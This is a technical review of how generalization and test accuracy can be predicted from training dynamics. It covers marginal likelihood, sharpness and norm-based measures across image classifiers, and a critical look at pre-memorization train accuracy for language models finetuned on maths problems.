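The gap between training on repeated data and training on fresh data is not always small. It grew when the training set was small or when the networks trained without cropped and flipped versions of the images. In a linear regression with 1,000 input dimensions and 20 examples, fresh data gave a far better model. The gap also depends on the measure used. For one of the networks, test loss differed drastically between the two runs even though soft error stayed close, because repeated training made the network extremely confident, including when it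 was wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found an empirical regularity in image classification but did not prove when it holds.

A forecaster with only 7,500 questions cannot run the fresh-data version. But the two runs are identical during the first epoch, because no example has repeated yet. An ordinary run of 100 epochs therefore shows the first hundredth of the fresh-data curve, and a forecast has to extrapolate the rest. That extrapolation has the same problem that Li and colleagues found. When Nakkiran and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through training, test error dropped in both runs, and an extrapolation from before the cut would have missed the drop.

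### Training speed and the marginal likelihood

Bayesian statistics offers a way to score the whole sequence of predictions. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, called the prior, and revises it after each example. The revised distribution is the posterior. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model gave to the entire training set *D* before seeing any of it:

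$$P(D) = \int P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\,dw$$

By the chain rule of probability, this is also a product of successive predictions:

$$P(D) = P(D_1)\,P(D_2 \mid D_1)\,P(D_3 \mid D_1, D_2)\cdots P(D_n \mid D_1,\dots,D_{n-1})$$

Each factor in the marginal likelihood is the probability a model gives to the next example after learning from all the earlier ones. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses, each measured before the model learns from that example. This sum is the area under a learning curve. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, therefore interpret the marginal likelihood as a measure of training speed, where a fast model needs few examples before it predicts well.

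The invented models below each train on five examples with yes-or-no labels and end up fitting all five perfectly. The table gives the probability each model assigned to the correct label beforehand.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Product of all five | Product of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
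| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Models A and B both finish with 100% training accuracy, but A's product is almost six times as large as B's. Their summed losses are 1.24 for A and 3.01 for B. A learned the pattern after two or three examples, while B's predictions were still close to chance on the fifth, so B must have fitted the labels mostly by memorizing them.

Lyle and colleagues connect this to gradient descent with a theorem about linear models. They draw initial weights from the prior, train to convergence on the first *i* − 1 examples, record the loss on example *i*, and repeat for every *i*. On average and up to a constant, the negative of the summed losses is a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The result extends to infinitely wide neural networks. For ordinary networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small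 batch of examples for each update, they only conjecture a similar mechanism, in which the training loss falls faster if an update on one batch also helps with the rest of the data. In their experiments, the summed training loss of such networks predicted final test accuracy.

### When the marginal likelihood picks the wrong model

Model C starts badly, recovers, and makes the best predictions of the three by the end, yet its product is barely above B's. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue that such mismatches arise because the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a trained model cares about predictions made after the data have arrived. If a model has a vague prior, its first few predictions can greatly lower its marginal likelihood, even if it then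 learns quickly and ends up accurate. They therefore reject the general claim that models which train faster have a higher marginal likelihood.

Their remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first *m* − 1 factors:

$$\log P(D_m,\dots,D_n \mid D_1,\dots,D_{m-1}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \log P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1})$$

In the table, dropping the first two factors puts C ahead of A. Lotfi and colleagues give a realistic version with 100 noisy points from a curve with nine frequencies. A model restricted to three frequencies underfits the curve, and a nine-frequency model fits it well, but the log marginal likelihood is higher for the restricted model (53.8 against 28.9). Conditioning on 85 of the points reverses the order, with 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.45 for the restricted one. The nine-frequency model already predicts new points better after about 50 examples,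 but the full marginal likelihood would remain higher for the restricted model until there were 297.

They found the same with image classifiers. DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet learned faster than ResNet-18 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 but ranked below them with more data. Across 25 networks, an approximate marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy under a narrow prior and negatively under a vague one, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively under both priors, though the largest convolutional networks fitted the trend less well because they were overconfident.

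This is a strong objection to scoring a model by its entire learning curve, but a weaker one to using the curve at all, since the conditional version is still calculated from predictions made before the model learned from each example. The conditional version is also close to ordinary validation, where a model is trained on most of the data and tested on the rest. Kang and colleagues' measure takes the best accuracy a model reaches on a question before memorization, so, as in the conditional version, a slow start doesn't lower the score. Their measure has no Bayesian derivation, however.

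### How the gap builds up

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, track the generalization gap itself, measured in loss instead of accuracy. Like Feldman, they compare a run on all *n* examples with a run that omits one, but they record how much higher the loss on the omitted example is. Averaged over examples, this difference Δ closely approximates the expected gap between test loss and training loss under some assumptions about how both losses change with the size of the training set. It starts at zero and follows

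$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = -c(t)\,\Delta(t) + \epsilon(t)$$

The term *ε* drives the two runs apart because their data differ by one example. It equals the variance of the gradients across training examples, divided by *n* − 1. The term *c* draws the runs back together, since they share all their other examples. If *ε* stayed at 0.02 and *c* at 0.1, for example, the gap would level off at 0.2. In practice both shrink as the network fits its data. The equation holds partly by definition, because Yang and Chaudhari define *c* as whatever rate makes it balance. They found empirically that *c* stays mostly positive, which limits the gap.

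Gradients shrink along with a network's errors, so a network that removes its errors quickly should accumulate a smaller gap. Yang and Chaudhari trained the same network to tell odd from even digits, once with true labels and once with random ones, and stopped both runs at the same training error. The gap was 0.118 with true labels and 1.372 with random ones. Their estimates, computed from the path of training, were accurate. For a network trained with SGD on 1,100 digits, they estimated a gap of 0.429, and the true value was 0.416. But computing *c* typically required training on 100 reduced datasets, so predicting test performance this way would take far more computation than holding back some examples for testing.

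The result seems to clash with Li and colleagues' theorem, in which the network with the small learning rate fits its data quickly and generalizes worse. But Yang and Chaudhari's argument about speed holds only if the other quantities in the equation stay the same, and changing the learning rate changes them too. They also measure speed in training time, whereas Lyle and colleagues count examples. Faster training is therefore not a safe guide to which learning rate will generalize better.

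### What carries over to finetuned language models

Most of these results are proofs about much simpler models or experiments on image classifiers.

| Result | Where it is a theorem | Status for a finetuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the smallest-norm fit | Linear models started at zero | Analogy: finetuning starts from pretrained weights |
| A large initial learning rate lowers test error | Two-layer networks on constructed data | Analogy |
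| First-pass accuracy equals test accuracy at that moment | Any model, if training and test questions share a source | Holds in the first epoch |
| Reusing data costs little accuracy | Nowhere; an experimental finding for image classifiers | Analogy |
| Summed losses bound the marginal likelihood | Linear and infinitely wide networks | Conjecture |
| The equation for the growth of the gap | Networks with a differentiable loss and infinitesimal steps | Applies to the loss, not to final answers |

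Nakkiran and colleagues also ran the experiments closest to language-model finetuning. They finetuned Image-GPT, a transformer pretrained to generate images, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The fully pretrained version generalized better than an early checkpoint and learned faster from fresh data. Pretraining had the same two effects on another image transformer. However, these models output a single label and their loss depended only on that label, whereas a language model's finetuning loss does not single out the final answer.

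Only the first-pass argument is unaffected by this mismatch, because *aᵢ* can be any score, including whether a sampled response ends in the right number. The argument does not hold if the model saw the training questions but not the test questions during pretraining. It also requires sampling a response to each question just before the update, which ordinary finetuning software does not do.

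## Comparisons across thousands of image classifiers

Theory suggests many predictors of test accuracy, including training speed, the sharpness of the minimum and the norm of the weights. To compare them, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute each measure from the weights and the training data, and check which measures track the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. If every network has nearly 100% training accuracy, the gap is about 100% minus test accuracy, so a measure that ranks networks by their gap also ranks them by test accuracy.

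### Distances to the decision boundary

An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The margin of a training image is the distance it would have to move before another class tied with the correct one. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, approximated this distance, which is intractable to compute exactly for a deep network, as

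$$d = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \rVert}$$

Here *f_i* is the score of the correct class and *f_j* is the highest score among the other classes. If the correct class leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by 4 per unit of distance, the margin is 0.5. The input *x* can be the image or the network's representation of it at a later layer.

The researchers measured margins at the input and three hidden layers. They divided each margin by the spread of the representations at that layer, because otherwise rescaling the weights could enlarge the margins without changing any prediction. They summarized the margins at each layer with five statistics, such as the median and quartiles, and used a linear regression on the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers to predict each network's gap between training and test accuracy.

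| Networks | Number | Range of gaps | Adjusted R² | R² on held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 points | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 points | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 points | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Adjusted R² penalizes each additional fitted coefficient. An earlier measure, which used margins only at the output layer, reached 0.73 on the convolutional networks.

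These R² values are high, but a wide range of gaps raises R², and some of the range here was artificial. Jiang and colleagues trained some of the convolutional networks on data with 20% wrong labels and regularized others so heavily that their training accuracy fell. They also trained every configuration two or three times, so unless they kept the copies together when splitting the networks, many held-out networks had the same configuration as a network used to fit the regression. They fitted separate coefficients for each group of networks, which requires networks with known test accuracy, and the coefficients may not work for another architecture.

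### Changing one setting at a time

The following year, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) reported a much larger comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings of a convolutional network: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. Three choices for each setting gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Including repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and evaluated over 40 generalization measures.

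They stopped each run when its training loss reached about 0.01, instead of after a fixed number of epochs. After a fixed number of epochs, some networks fit the training data more closely than others, and training loss alone can then predict the gap very well. Stopping at equal loss removes this predictor and shows whether a measure adds anything to it. Because they estimated the loss from 100 random batches, small differences remained, and even these correlated weakly with the gap. Nearly all the networks had training accuracy above 99%.

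They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation *τ*, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A *τ* of 0.5 means that three pairs in four are in the right order. But *τ* calculated over all pairs can be high for a measure that only reflects one influential setting. In these experiments, a measure that captured a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a *τ* of 0.362.

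Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated *τ* within groups of three networks that differed in a single setting. They averaged the results over all groups and then over the seven settings to get a score called Ψ. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of only 0.11. In the table below, a positive number means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to have larger gaps.

| Measure | Ψ | Only the learning rate varies | *τ* over all pairs |
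|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.516 | 0.762 | 0.484 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.049 | 0.373 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.292 | 0.427 | 0.311 |
| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.098 | 0.376 | 0.070 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.052 | 0.174 | 0.073 |
| Updates needed to go from a loss of 0.1 to 0.01 | −0.016 | −0.014 | −0.088 |
| Updates needed to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.279 | −0.255 | −0.264 |
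| Distance from the initial weights | −0.341 | −0.718 | −0.263 |
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | −0.665 | −0.537 |

The best measure was a version of sharpness based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their own size, before training error exceeds 10%. It correctly ordered about 76% of the pairs of models that differed in one setting, and about 88% of those that differed only in learning rate. But the simple rule that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap correctly ordered about 87% of the learning-rate pairs, so measuring sharpness was hardly better there than looking at the learning rate.

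Networks that needed more updates to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalization gaps, contrary to the idea that fast learners generalize better. Speed after that point made almost no difference. Slower training probably went with smaller gaps in part because dropout and weight decay both slow down fitting and reduce the gap. The correlation between the number of updates and the gap was −0.861 when only dropout varied but +0.440 when only depth varied, so whether slow training predicted a smaller gap depended on what had slowed it. This doesn't refute Lyle and colleagues' result, since they measure speed in examples, not updates.

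Gradient variance, which measures how much the gradient differs between batches, was more useful when measured at the end of training than after one epoch. The end-of-training measurement correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings.

The spectral bound is a theorem's upper limit on the generalization gap, calculated from the most each layer can stretch its input. Its correlation with the gap was negative for every setting, although a higher bound should go with a larger gap. This does not disprove the theorem, because the limit may be far too loose to rank networks.

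### Correlation and cause

Even when only one setting changes, that setting may affect both the measure and the gap without the measure affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing how much a measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap once up to two of the settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.054, which was good compared with the 0.050 scored by the true gap with random noise of five points added. But the researchers could not condition on all seven settings, because nothing would then vary, and they called their approach only a small step towards identifying causes.

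A measure can predict test accuracy well even when changing the measure directly would not affect accuracy. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the smallest weights that separate the classes by a required margin. The norm of those weights gives a valid bound on the error because it reflects how far apart the classes are. Doubling the weights after training doubles the norm but changes no prediction.

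### Failures that an average hides

A Ψ of 0.516 means that a measure gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong on average. It might be wrong a quarter of the time for every kind of change, or always wrong for a quarter of the kinds of change. The difference matters to anyone who might make a change that the measure always gets wrong.

Dziugaite and colleagues therefore looked at the worst case. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each measure predicted the wrong direction with every seed for at least one change of setting. They discarded comparisons in which the two generalization gaps differed by less than sampling noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width. Without this filter, most of the apparent successes and failures for width would have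 been due to chance.

When the learning rate was varied, measures based on norms did better than the others in the 2020 analysis, whereas sharpness measures had done better in 2019. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, the ranges of settings differed, and the 2020 analysis pooled two datasets. A ranking that changes with such details is a weak basis for choosing a measure for a new kind of network.

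*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. For one of its three architectures, the paper shows the errors separately for each setting. Many measures ordered pairs no better than chance when the learning rate varied, but a wider range of measures worked when weight decay varied.

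They also used each measure to choose one network from a set, and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest gap on corrupted images) to 1 (the largest). The best sharpness measure scored 0.132 on average, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on held-out clean images and 0.394 for random choice. The uncertainty intervals for sharpness and held-out accuracy overlap, so the advantage of sharpness is unproven. A network with a small gap can still have low accuracy if it also does badly on its training images.

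Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked for changes that alter a measure but hardly affect test error. They focused on one of the better measures from 2019, the path norm, which multiplies the weights along every route from input to output and combines the products. They trained ResNet-50 with the Adam optimizer on images of clothing, using training sets of different sizes. For the smallest training sets, the path norm was around 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.01 and between 100,000 and 1,000,000 at a rate of 0.001. At the lower rate, it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error was similar at both rates.

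The path norm also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%, rising with Adam and slowly falling with SGD. A prediction based on it would depend on when training stopped, even if the network's accuracy had stopped changing. Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it responds to the optimizer, the learning rate, harder data and continued training.

### Differences between repeated runs

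Sharpness and norms describe a single trained network. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, instead train several networks and compare their predictions on new inputs, without needing the correct labels. Inconsistency is the average difference between the predictions of two networks trained on the same data with different random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of examples:

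$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(f(\theta, x)\,\|\,f(\theta', x)\right)\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Instability is the corresponding difference between average predictions when the training set changes. Johnson and Zhang proved an upper bound on the generalization gap that depends on the sum of inconsistency and instability, and on how much information the final weights contain about the training set. They could not estimate this information in practice, so they tested experimentally whether inconsistency and instability were enough.

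When the learning rate stayed constant until the end of training, the sum predicted the gap only among runs with the same rate. Higher rates left more random movement in the final weights, which raised inconsistency without a matching rise in the gap. Decaying the rate towards zero or averaging the weights over recent updates made the sum predictive across learning rates. Inconsistency alone then did almost as well, and measuring it doesn't require training on several different datasets.

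They then compared inconsistency with two sharpness measures in ten combinations of data and network, each with 16 to 20 trained models. They predicted each model's gap from a line fitted to the others. The errors were 0.09 to 0.27 for inconsistency, 0.21 to 0.98 for one sharpness measure and 0.50 to 1.00 for the other, where an error near 1 is very poor. Within each combination, the models differed mainly in whether training encouraged consistency, flatness, both or neither, so the test covers a narrower range of choices than the 2019 study. The comparison also favoured inconsistency, which used extra unlabelled data. When the sharpness measures used held-out labelled data, their errors mostly fell, and in two of the ten combinations one of them predicted the gap better than inconsistency did.

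Low inconsistency doesn't guarantee good predictions, because networks can agree on the same wrong answer. A training procedure with no randomness would have zero inconsistency whatever its test accuracy, and Johnson and Zhang note that their bound may not be useful in that case.

### Other architectures and language models

Measures that work within one family of networks often fail in another. Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*, studied measures that use only the weights of individual layers. Some correlations with test accuracy and the generalization gap reached 0.9 among networks that differed in layer width, but none exceeded 0.5 among networks with different types of layers.

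They also trained 6,720 configurations and saved each one after every epoch. Correlations with test accuracy levelled off after about 10 of the 70 epochs, while correlations with the gap levelled off after about 40. The weights can therefore contain information about accuracy well before training ends, but not at the very start, when random initial values still dominate them.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that some earlier failures came from combining sharpness and complexity in one formula. They consider only pairs in which one network is both less sharp and less complex than the other, and count how often that network still has the larger generalization gap. When they pooled four architectures, this happened in 29.9% of such pairs if complexity was measured by the norm of the weights, and in 2.1% if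 it was measured by the size of the network's outputs. For one architecture, a WideResNet without batch normalization, the rate was still 31.3% when they used output size.

The low error rates exclude every pair on which sharpness and complexity disagree. Cheng and colleagues also define the gap as a difference in loss. Large outputs increase the loss whenever a network is confidently wrong, so output size may predict this gap better than it predicts accuracy.

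There is less evidence for transformers. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new sharpness measure correlated strongly with the generalization gap in two sets of image classifiers, 56 vision transformers and 72 finetuned versions of CLIP (a model pretrained on images and text), while the other sharpness measures did not.

Two of Johnson and Zhang's ten cases used text. In these, they finetuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, to classify pairs of sentences. Inconsistency had errors of 0.15 and 0.18, while the better sharpness measure in each case had errors of 0.58 and 0.87. The model chose among two or three labels, a task much closer to image classification than to writing out a solution.

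LoRA, a common way to finetune larger language models, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have barely discussed whether sharpness correlates with generalization in LoRA. Kang and colleagues did compare three older measures with accuracy before memorization, using language models finetuned to write out solutions.

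## Accuracy before memorization as a predictor in finetuning

Kang and colleagues tested whether their measure, pre-memorization train accuracy, could distinguish finetuned language models that all answer their training questions correctly but have different test accuracies. The models write out solutions to maths problems.

### The finetuning runs

They started from two pretrained models, Meta's Llama3 8B and Google's Gemma2 9B, which have about eight and nine billion weights. They finetuned each on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems with worked solutions.

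| Model and data | Runs | Range of peak learning rates | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B, GSM8K | 13 | 5×10⁻⁷ to 2×10⁻⁴ | 128 |
| Llama3 8B, MATH | 11 | 5×10⁻⁷ to 2×10⁻⁴ | 24 |
| Gemma2 9B, GSM8K | 14 | 5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁴ | 32 |
| Gemma2 9B, MATH | 14 | 5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁴ | 32 |

The highest learning rate was 400 times the lowest for Llama and 1,000 times the lowest for Gemma. In every run, the rate rose to its peak over a short warm-up, then decayed. Runs on the full training set lasted one, three or six epochs. Each combination of model and data also had a run of six epochs on half the data and one of 12 epochs on a quarter. These two runs had as many updates as three epochs on the full set, but the model saw each question more times.

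Each point in the resulting plots is a checkpoint, so one run contributes several points, which are not independent of each other. Each plot covers only 11 to 14 separate runs.

### Two routes to a copied solution

At each epoch, Kang and colleagues compared the share of sampled responses to each training question that ended in the correct answer with the perplexity of the target trace. Together, these measurements show how a model came to fit the question. On the problem about Natalia's clips, one model might first reach the correct answer, 72, in its own words while the target trace still has a high perplexity, and copy the trace only in a later epoch. Another might keep answering 144 until it switches directly to reproducing the trace. By the last epoch, both models answer 72 every time and give the trace a perplexity close to 1.

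Kang and colleagues plotted these histories for three models finetuned on GSM8K for six epochs at different peak learning rates. The models differed in how many questions they solved before copying the solution. A model that goes straight from wrong answers to copying the solution may have learned little more than to link that question to that text, which would not help it with a new question.

The learning rate affects how soon a model starts memorizing. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA at five learning rates. The model memorized faster at 2×10⁻⁴ than at 5×10⁻⁵, while at 2×10⁻⁶ it still answered fewer than 70% of its training questions correctly after ten epochs. Faster memorization leaves fewer epochs in which a model can solve a question in its own words, which could explain why a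 high rate ends in perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy. At a very low rate, the model memorizes little but may also learn little.

### Building the measure

Let $A_m(i)$ be the model's sampled accuracy on training question *i* after epoch *m*, and $P_m(i)$ the perplexity of that question's target trace. The experimenter picks a threshold *p*. The first step sets the accuracy to zero wherever the perplexity is at or below the threshold:

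$$\text{Masked}_m(i) = A_m(i)\cdot \mathbb{1}[P_m(i) > p]$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second step takes the highest masked accuracy so far and caps it at the current accuracy:

$$\text{PreMem}_m(i) = \min\left\{\max_{m' \le m} \text{Masked}_{m'}(i),\; A_m(i)\right\}$$

The pre-memorization train accuracy after epoch *m* is the average over all training questions. Here is an invented example with two questions, four epochs and a threshold of 1.2.

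| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Score after epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips question: accuracy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | |
| Clips question: perplexity | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.01 | |
| Clips question: masked accuracy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bakery question: accuracy | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Bakery question: perplexity | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.05 | 1.01 | |
| Bakery question: masked accuracy | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

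Training accuracy after epoch 4 is 1.0, but accuracy before memorization is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. The model could often solve the clips question before it had memorized the solution, but could rarely solve the bakery question. The 0.9 in epoch 3 doesn't count, because by then the perplexity had fallen to 1.08.

The cap matters when a model gets worse at a question. If its accuracy on the clips question had dropped to 0.4 in epoch 4, the score would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. Kang and colleagues say such drops are uncommon.

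A trace can count as "memorized" here even when the model is far from copying it exactly. At a perplexity of 1.2, a model would almost never reproduce a 100-token trace word for word in an ordinary random sample. The threshold is chosen to make the average match test accuracy, so it may not mark the point where copying begins.

### How closely it matched test accuracy

| Model and data | R² between accuracy before memorization and test accuracy |
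|---|---|
| Llama3 8B, GSM8K | 0.94 |
| Llama3 8B, MATH | 0.95 |
| Gemma2 9B, GSM8K | 0.97 |
| Gemma2 9B, MATH | 0.88 |

Kang and colleagues also plotted ordinary training accuracy against test accuracy for the same Llama runs on GSM8K and found no strong correlation. The conference version, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2025), makes a slightly bolder claim than the 2024 version. It says that accuracy before memorization predicts test accuracy "almost perfectly", with an R² of at least 0.9, compared with 0.88 in the earlier version.

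With an R² of 0.94, the typical prediction error is still about a quarter of the standard deviation of the test accuracies. If that standard deviation is 15 points, the typical error is 3.7 points at an R² of 0.94 and 5.2 points at an R² of 0.88. The predictor could easily rank two learning rates in the wrong order if their test accuracies differ by two points.

The right threshold depends on the pretrained model and the task, so each of the four plots has its own. Within a plot, one threshold works across learning rates, numbers of epochs and amounts of data. This supports using the measure to compare different ways of finetuning Llama3 8B on GSM8K, but comparing a finetuned Llama with a finetuned Gemma would first require calibrating a threshold for each.

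The measure estimates test accuracy only at the epoch where it is computed, so predicting accuracy after epoch 6 from its value after epoch 2 still requires extrapolation. *TuneAhead* (2026), which tries to predict finetuning results before full training begins, notes that extrapolating from short training curves works poorly for language models, because performance can fall and then recover, or improve late in training.

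### The comparison with older measures

Kang and colleagues compared their measure with three older ones, using the Llama runs on GSM8K.

- For gradient variance, they computed the gradient on five batches, took the variance of each weight's gradient across the batches, and averaged over all weights.
- For distance from initialization, they summed the squared changes in the weights since the start of finetuning.
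- Average thresholded confidence estimates test accuracy from the probability that a model gives to its own responses.

They plotted the measures against the generalization gap, but in the text they describe the result as a correlation with test accuracy. They list four correlation coefficients from left to right without naming the measure each belongs to. If the coefficients follow the order in which the text introduces the measures, they are 0.98 for accuracy before memorization, −0.72 for gradient variance, 0.59 for distance and −0.04 for thresholded confidence.

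The correlation of 0.98 is positive, although a model with high accuracy before memorization should have a small gap. Presumably the plotted quantity is a predicted gap, training accuracy minus accuracy before memorization. Training accuracy would then be part of both the predicted and the true gap, which alone would raise the correlation. The R² of 0.94 for the same model and dataset does not have this problem, so it is the better figure.

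Gradient variance did worse but was still informative. Its correlation of −0.72 corresponds to an R² of about 0.52 after fitting a line. In the image classifiers that Jiang and colleagues compared in 2019, higher gradient variance at the end of training went with larger gaps, and greater distance from the initial weights went with smaller ones. Under the assignment above, both signs are reversed here.

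One likely reason is that the image classifiers all stopped at about the same training loss, whereas these checkpoints come from every stage of training. As a language model fits its training questions, its gradients shrink, its weights move further from where they started, and the gap between its training and test performance widens. Both measures may mostly reflect how far training has gone.

The comparison was less fair to thresholded confidence. Kang and colleagues set its threshold with one model, trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, so that the share of test questions above the threshold equalled that model's test accuracy. They then estimated every other model's test accuracy as the share of *training* questions above that threshold. But the method is designed for unlabeled held-out questions. A model that has memorized its training solutions generates them with near-certain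 confidence, so almost every training question would exceed the threshold, regardless of how the model does on new ones. The −0.04 is therefore weak evidence about how the method would perform on held-out questions.

The comparison also leaves out disagreement between repeated runs, which predicted the gap well in Johnson and Zhang's experiments with RoBERTa.

### Tuning the threshold on test accuracy

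A more serious objection is that Kang and colleagues need answers to new questions to set the threshold, when the measure is supposed to show how a model will do on such questions. They try a range of values and keep the one that best predicts test accuracy.

The threshold has a large effect on the score. Perplexity is never below 1, so at a threshold just under 1 nothing counts as memorized and the score equals ordinary training accuracy. At a very high threshold, everything counts as memorized and the score is zero. In between, raising the threshold lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. In the invented case above, the average after epoch 4 changes as follows.

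| Threshold | Clips question | Bakery question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.04 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.07 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 1.55 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

With thousands of questions, the average changes much more smoothly as the threshold varies. So for nearly any single checkpoint whose test accuracy is below its training accuracy, some threshold will match the test accuracy closely. Evidence for the measure has to come from the same threshold working for other runs, not from such a match.

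Kang and colleagues checked this for Llama on GSM8K. They calibrated the threshold on one to three runs, and it gave a high R² on the remaining runs. They also calibrated it on half of the test questions and got a high R² on the other half. R² declined gradually as the threshold moved away from its best value, so the result does not depend on an exact threshold.

This is a good reply to the overfitting objection, since a single fitted number can't track the test accuracies of a dozen different runs unless the measure contains information about them. The split by runs is the more informative check, because splitting the questions mainly rules out a threshold that suits particular test questions, which was never very likely with one adjustable number. But the held-out runs came from the same grid of settings as the others, with the same optimizer, batch size and training set.

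The calibration runs must differ in test accuracy and include memorization. In a run with no memorization, every threshold below the observed perplexities gives the same score, so such a run can't show which threshold is right. Anyone using the measure therefore has to train at least one model that copies a good deal of its training set and measure its test accuracy.

Calibration probably also compensates for biases in opposite directions. Accuracy before memorization can be too high because training on a question may teach the model its answer before the trace's perplexity reaches the threshold. Taking the best of several noisy measurements also raises it. If a model's true accuracy on a question is 0.5 for three epochs before it memorizes the trace, and the experimenter samples four responses each epoch, the highest of the three measured accuracies will average about 0.7.

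Conversely, if the model memorizes a question's trace early, the question's score can't rise above the best accuracy the model reached on it before memorization, as long as the trace stays memorized. The model may later learn enough to solve that kind of question without help, but the score won't reflect this because masked accuracy is zero for memorized traces.

A well-chosen threshold makes these errors roughly cancel, and in these experiments they seem to have kept cancelling as the learning rate changed. They may not cancel under a different measurement schedule. Evaluating the model four times per epoch instead of once means taking the maximum over more values, so the score for the same run and threshold can only rise or stay the same. Someone who changes how often they measure, or how many responses they sample, should recalibrate the threshold.

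### Runs that memorized little

If a model has memorized almost nothing, the masking step has little effect, and the cap makes the score equal to current training accuracy. Training accuracy is then already close to test accuracy, so these checkpoints would fall near the line of equality even if training accuracy alone were the predictor.

The sweeps probably contain many of them. Of the 52 runs, 22 either used the lowest learning rate or lasted a single epoch. The early checkpoints of the longer runs also qualify. They can raise R² considerably, as in this invented sweep.

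| Invented run | Memorized much of its training set | Test accuracy | Predicted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 20% | 21% |
| B | No | 35% | 36% |
| C | Yes | 55% | 60% |
| D | Yes | 60% | 56% |
| E | Yes | 65% | 62% |

R² is 0.96 over all five runs but exactly 0 over runs C, D and E alone, where the predictions are no better than predicting 60% each time.

Kang and colleagues' own comparison with training accuracy partly answers this objection. Suppose training accuracy in the invented sweep was 21% and 36% for runs A and B and 99% for the others. Its correlation with test accuracy would then be 0.97, almost as high as that of accuracy before memorization. If the runs with little memorization produced the whole result, ordinary training accuracy should also have predicted test accuracy well in the real sweep. It did not, at least for Llama on GSM8K, so the masking must have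 moved the models that memorized a lot to roughly the right level.

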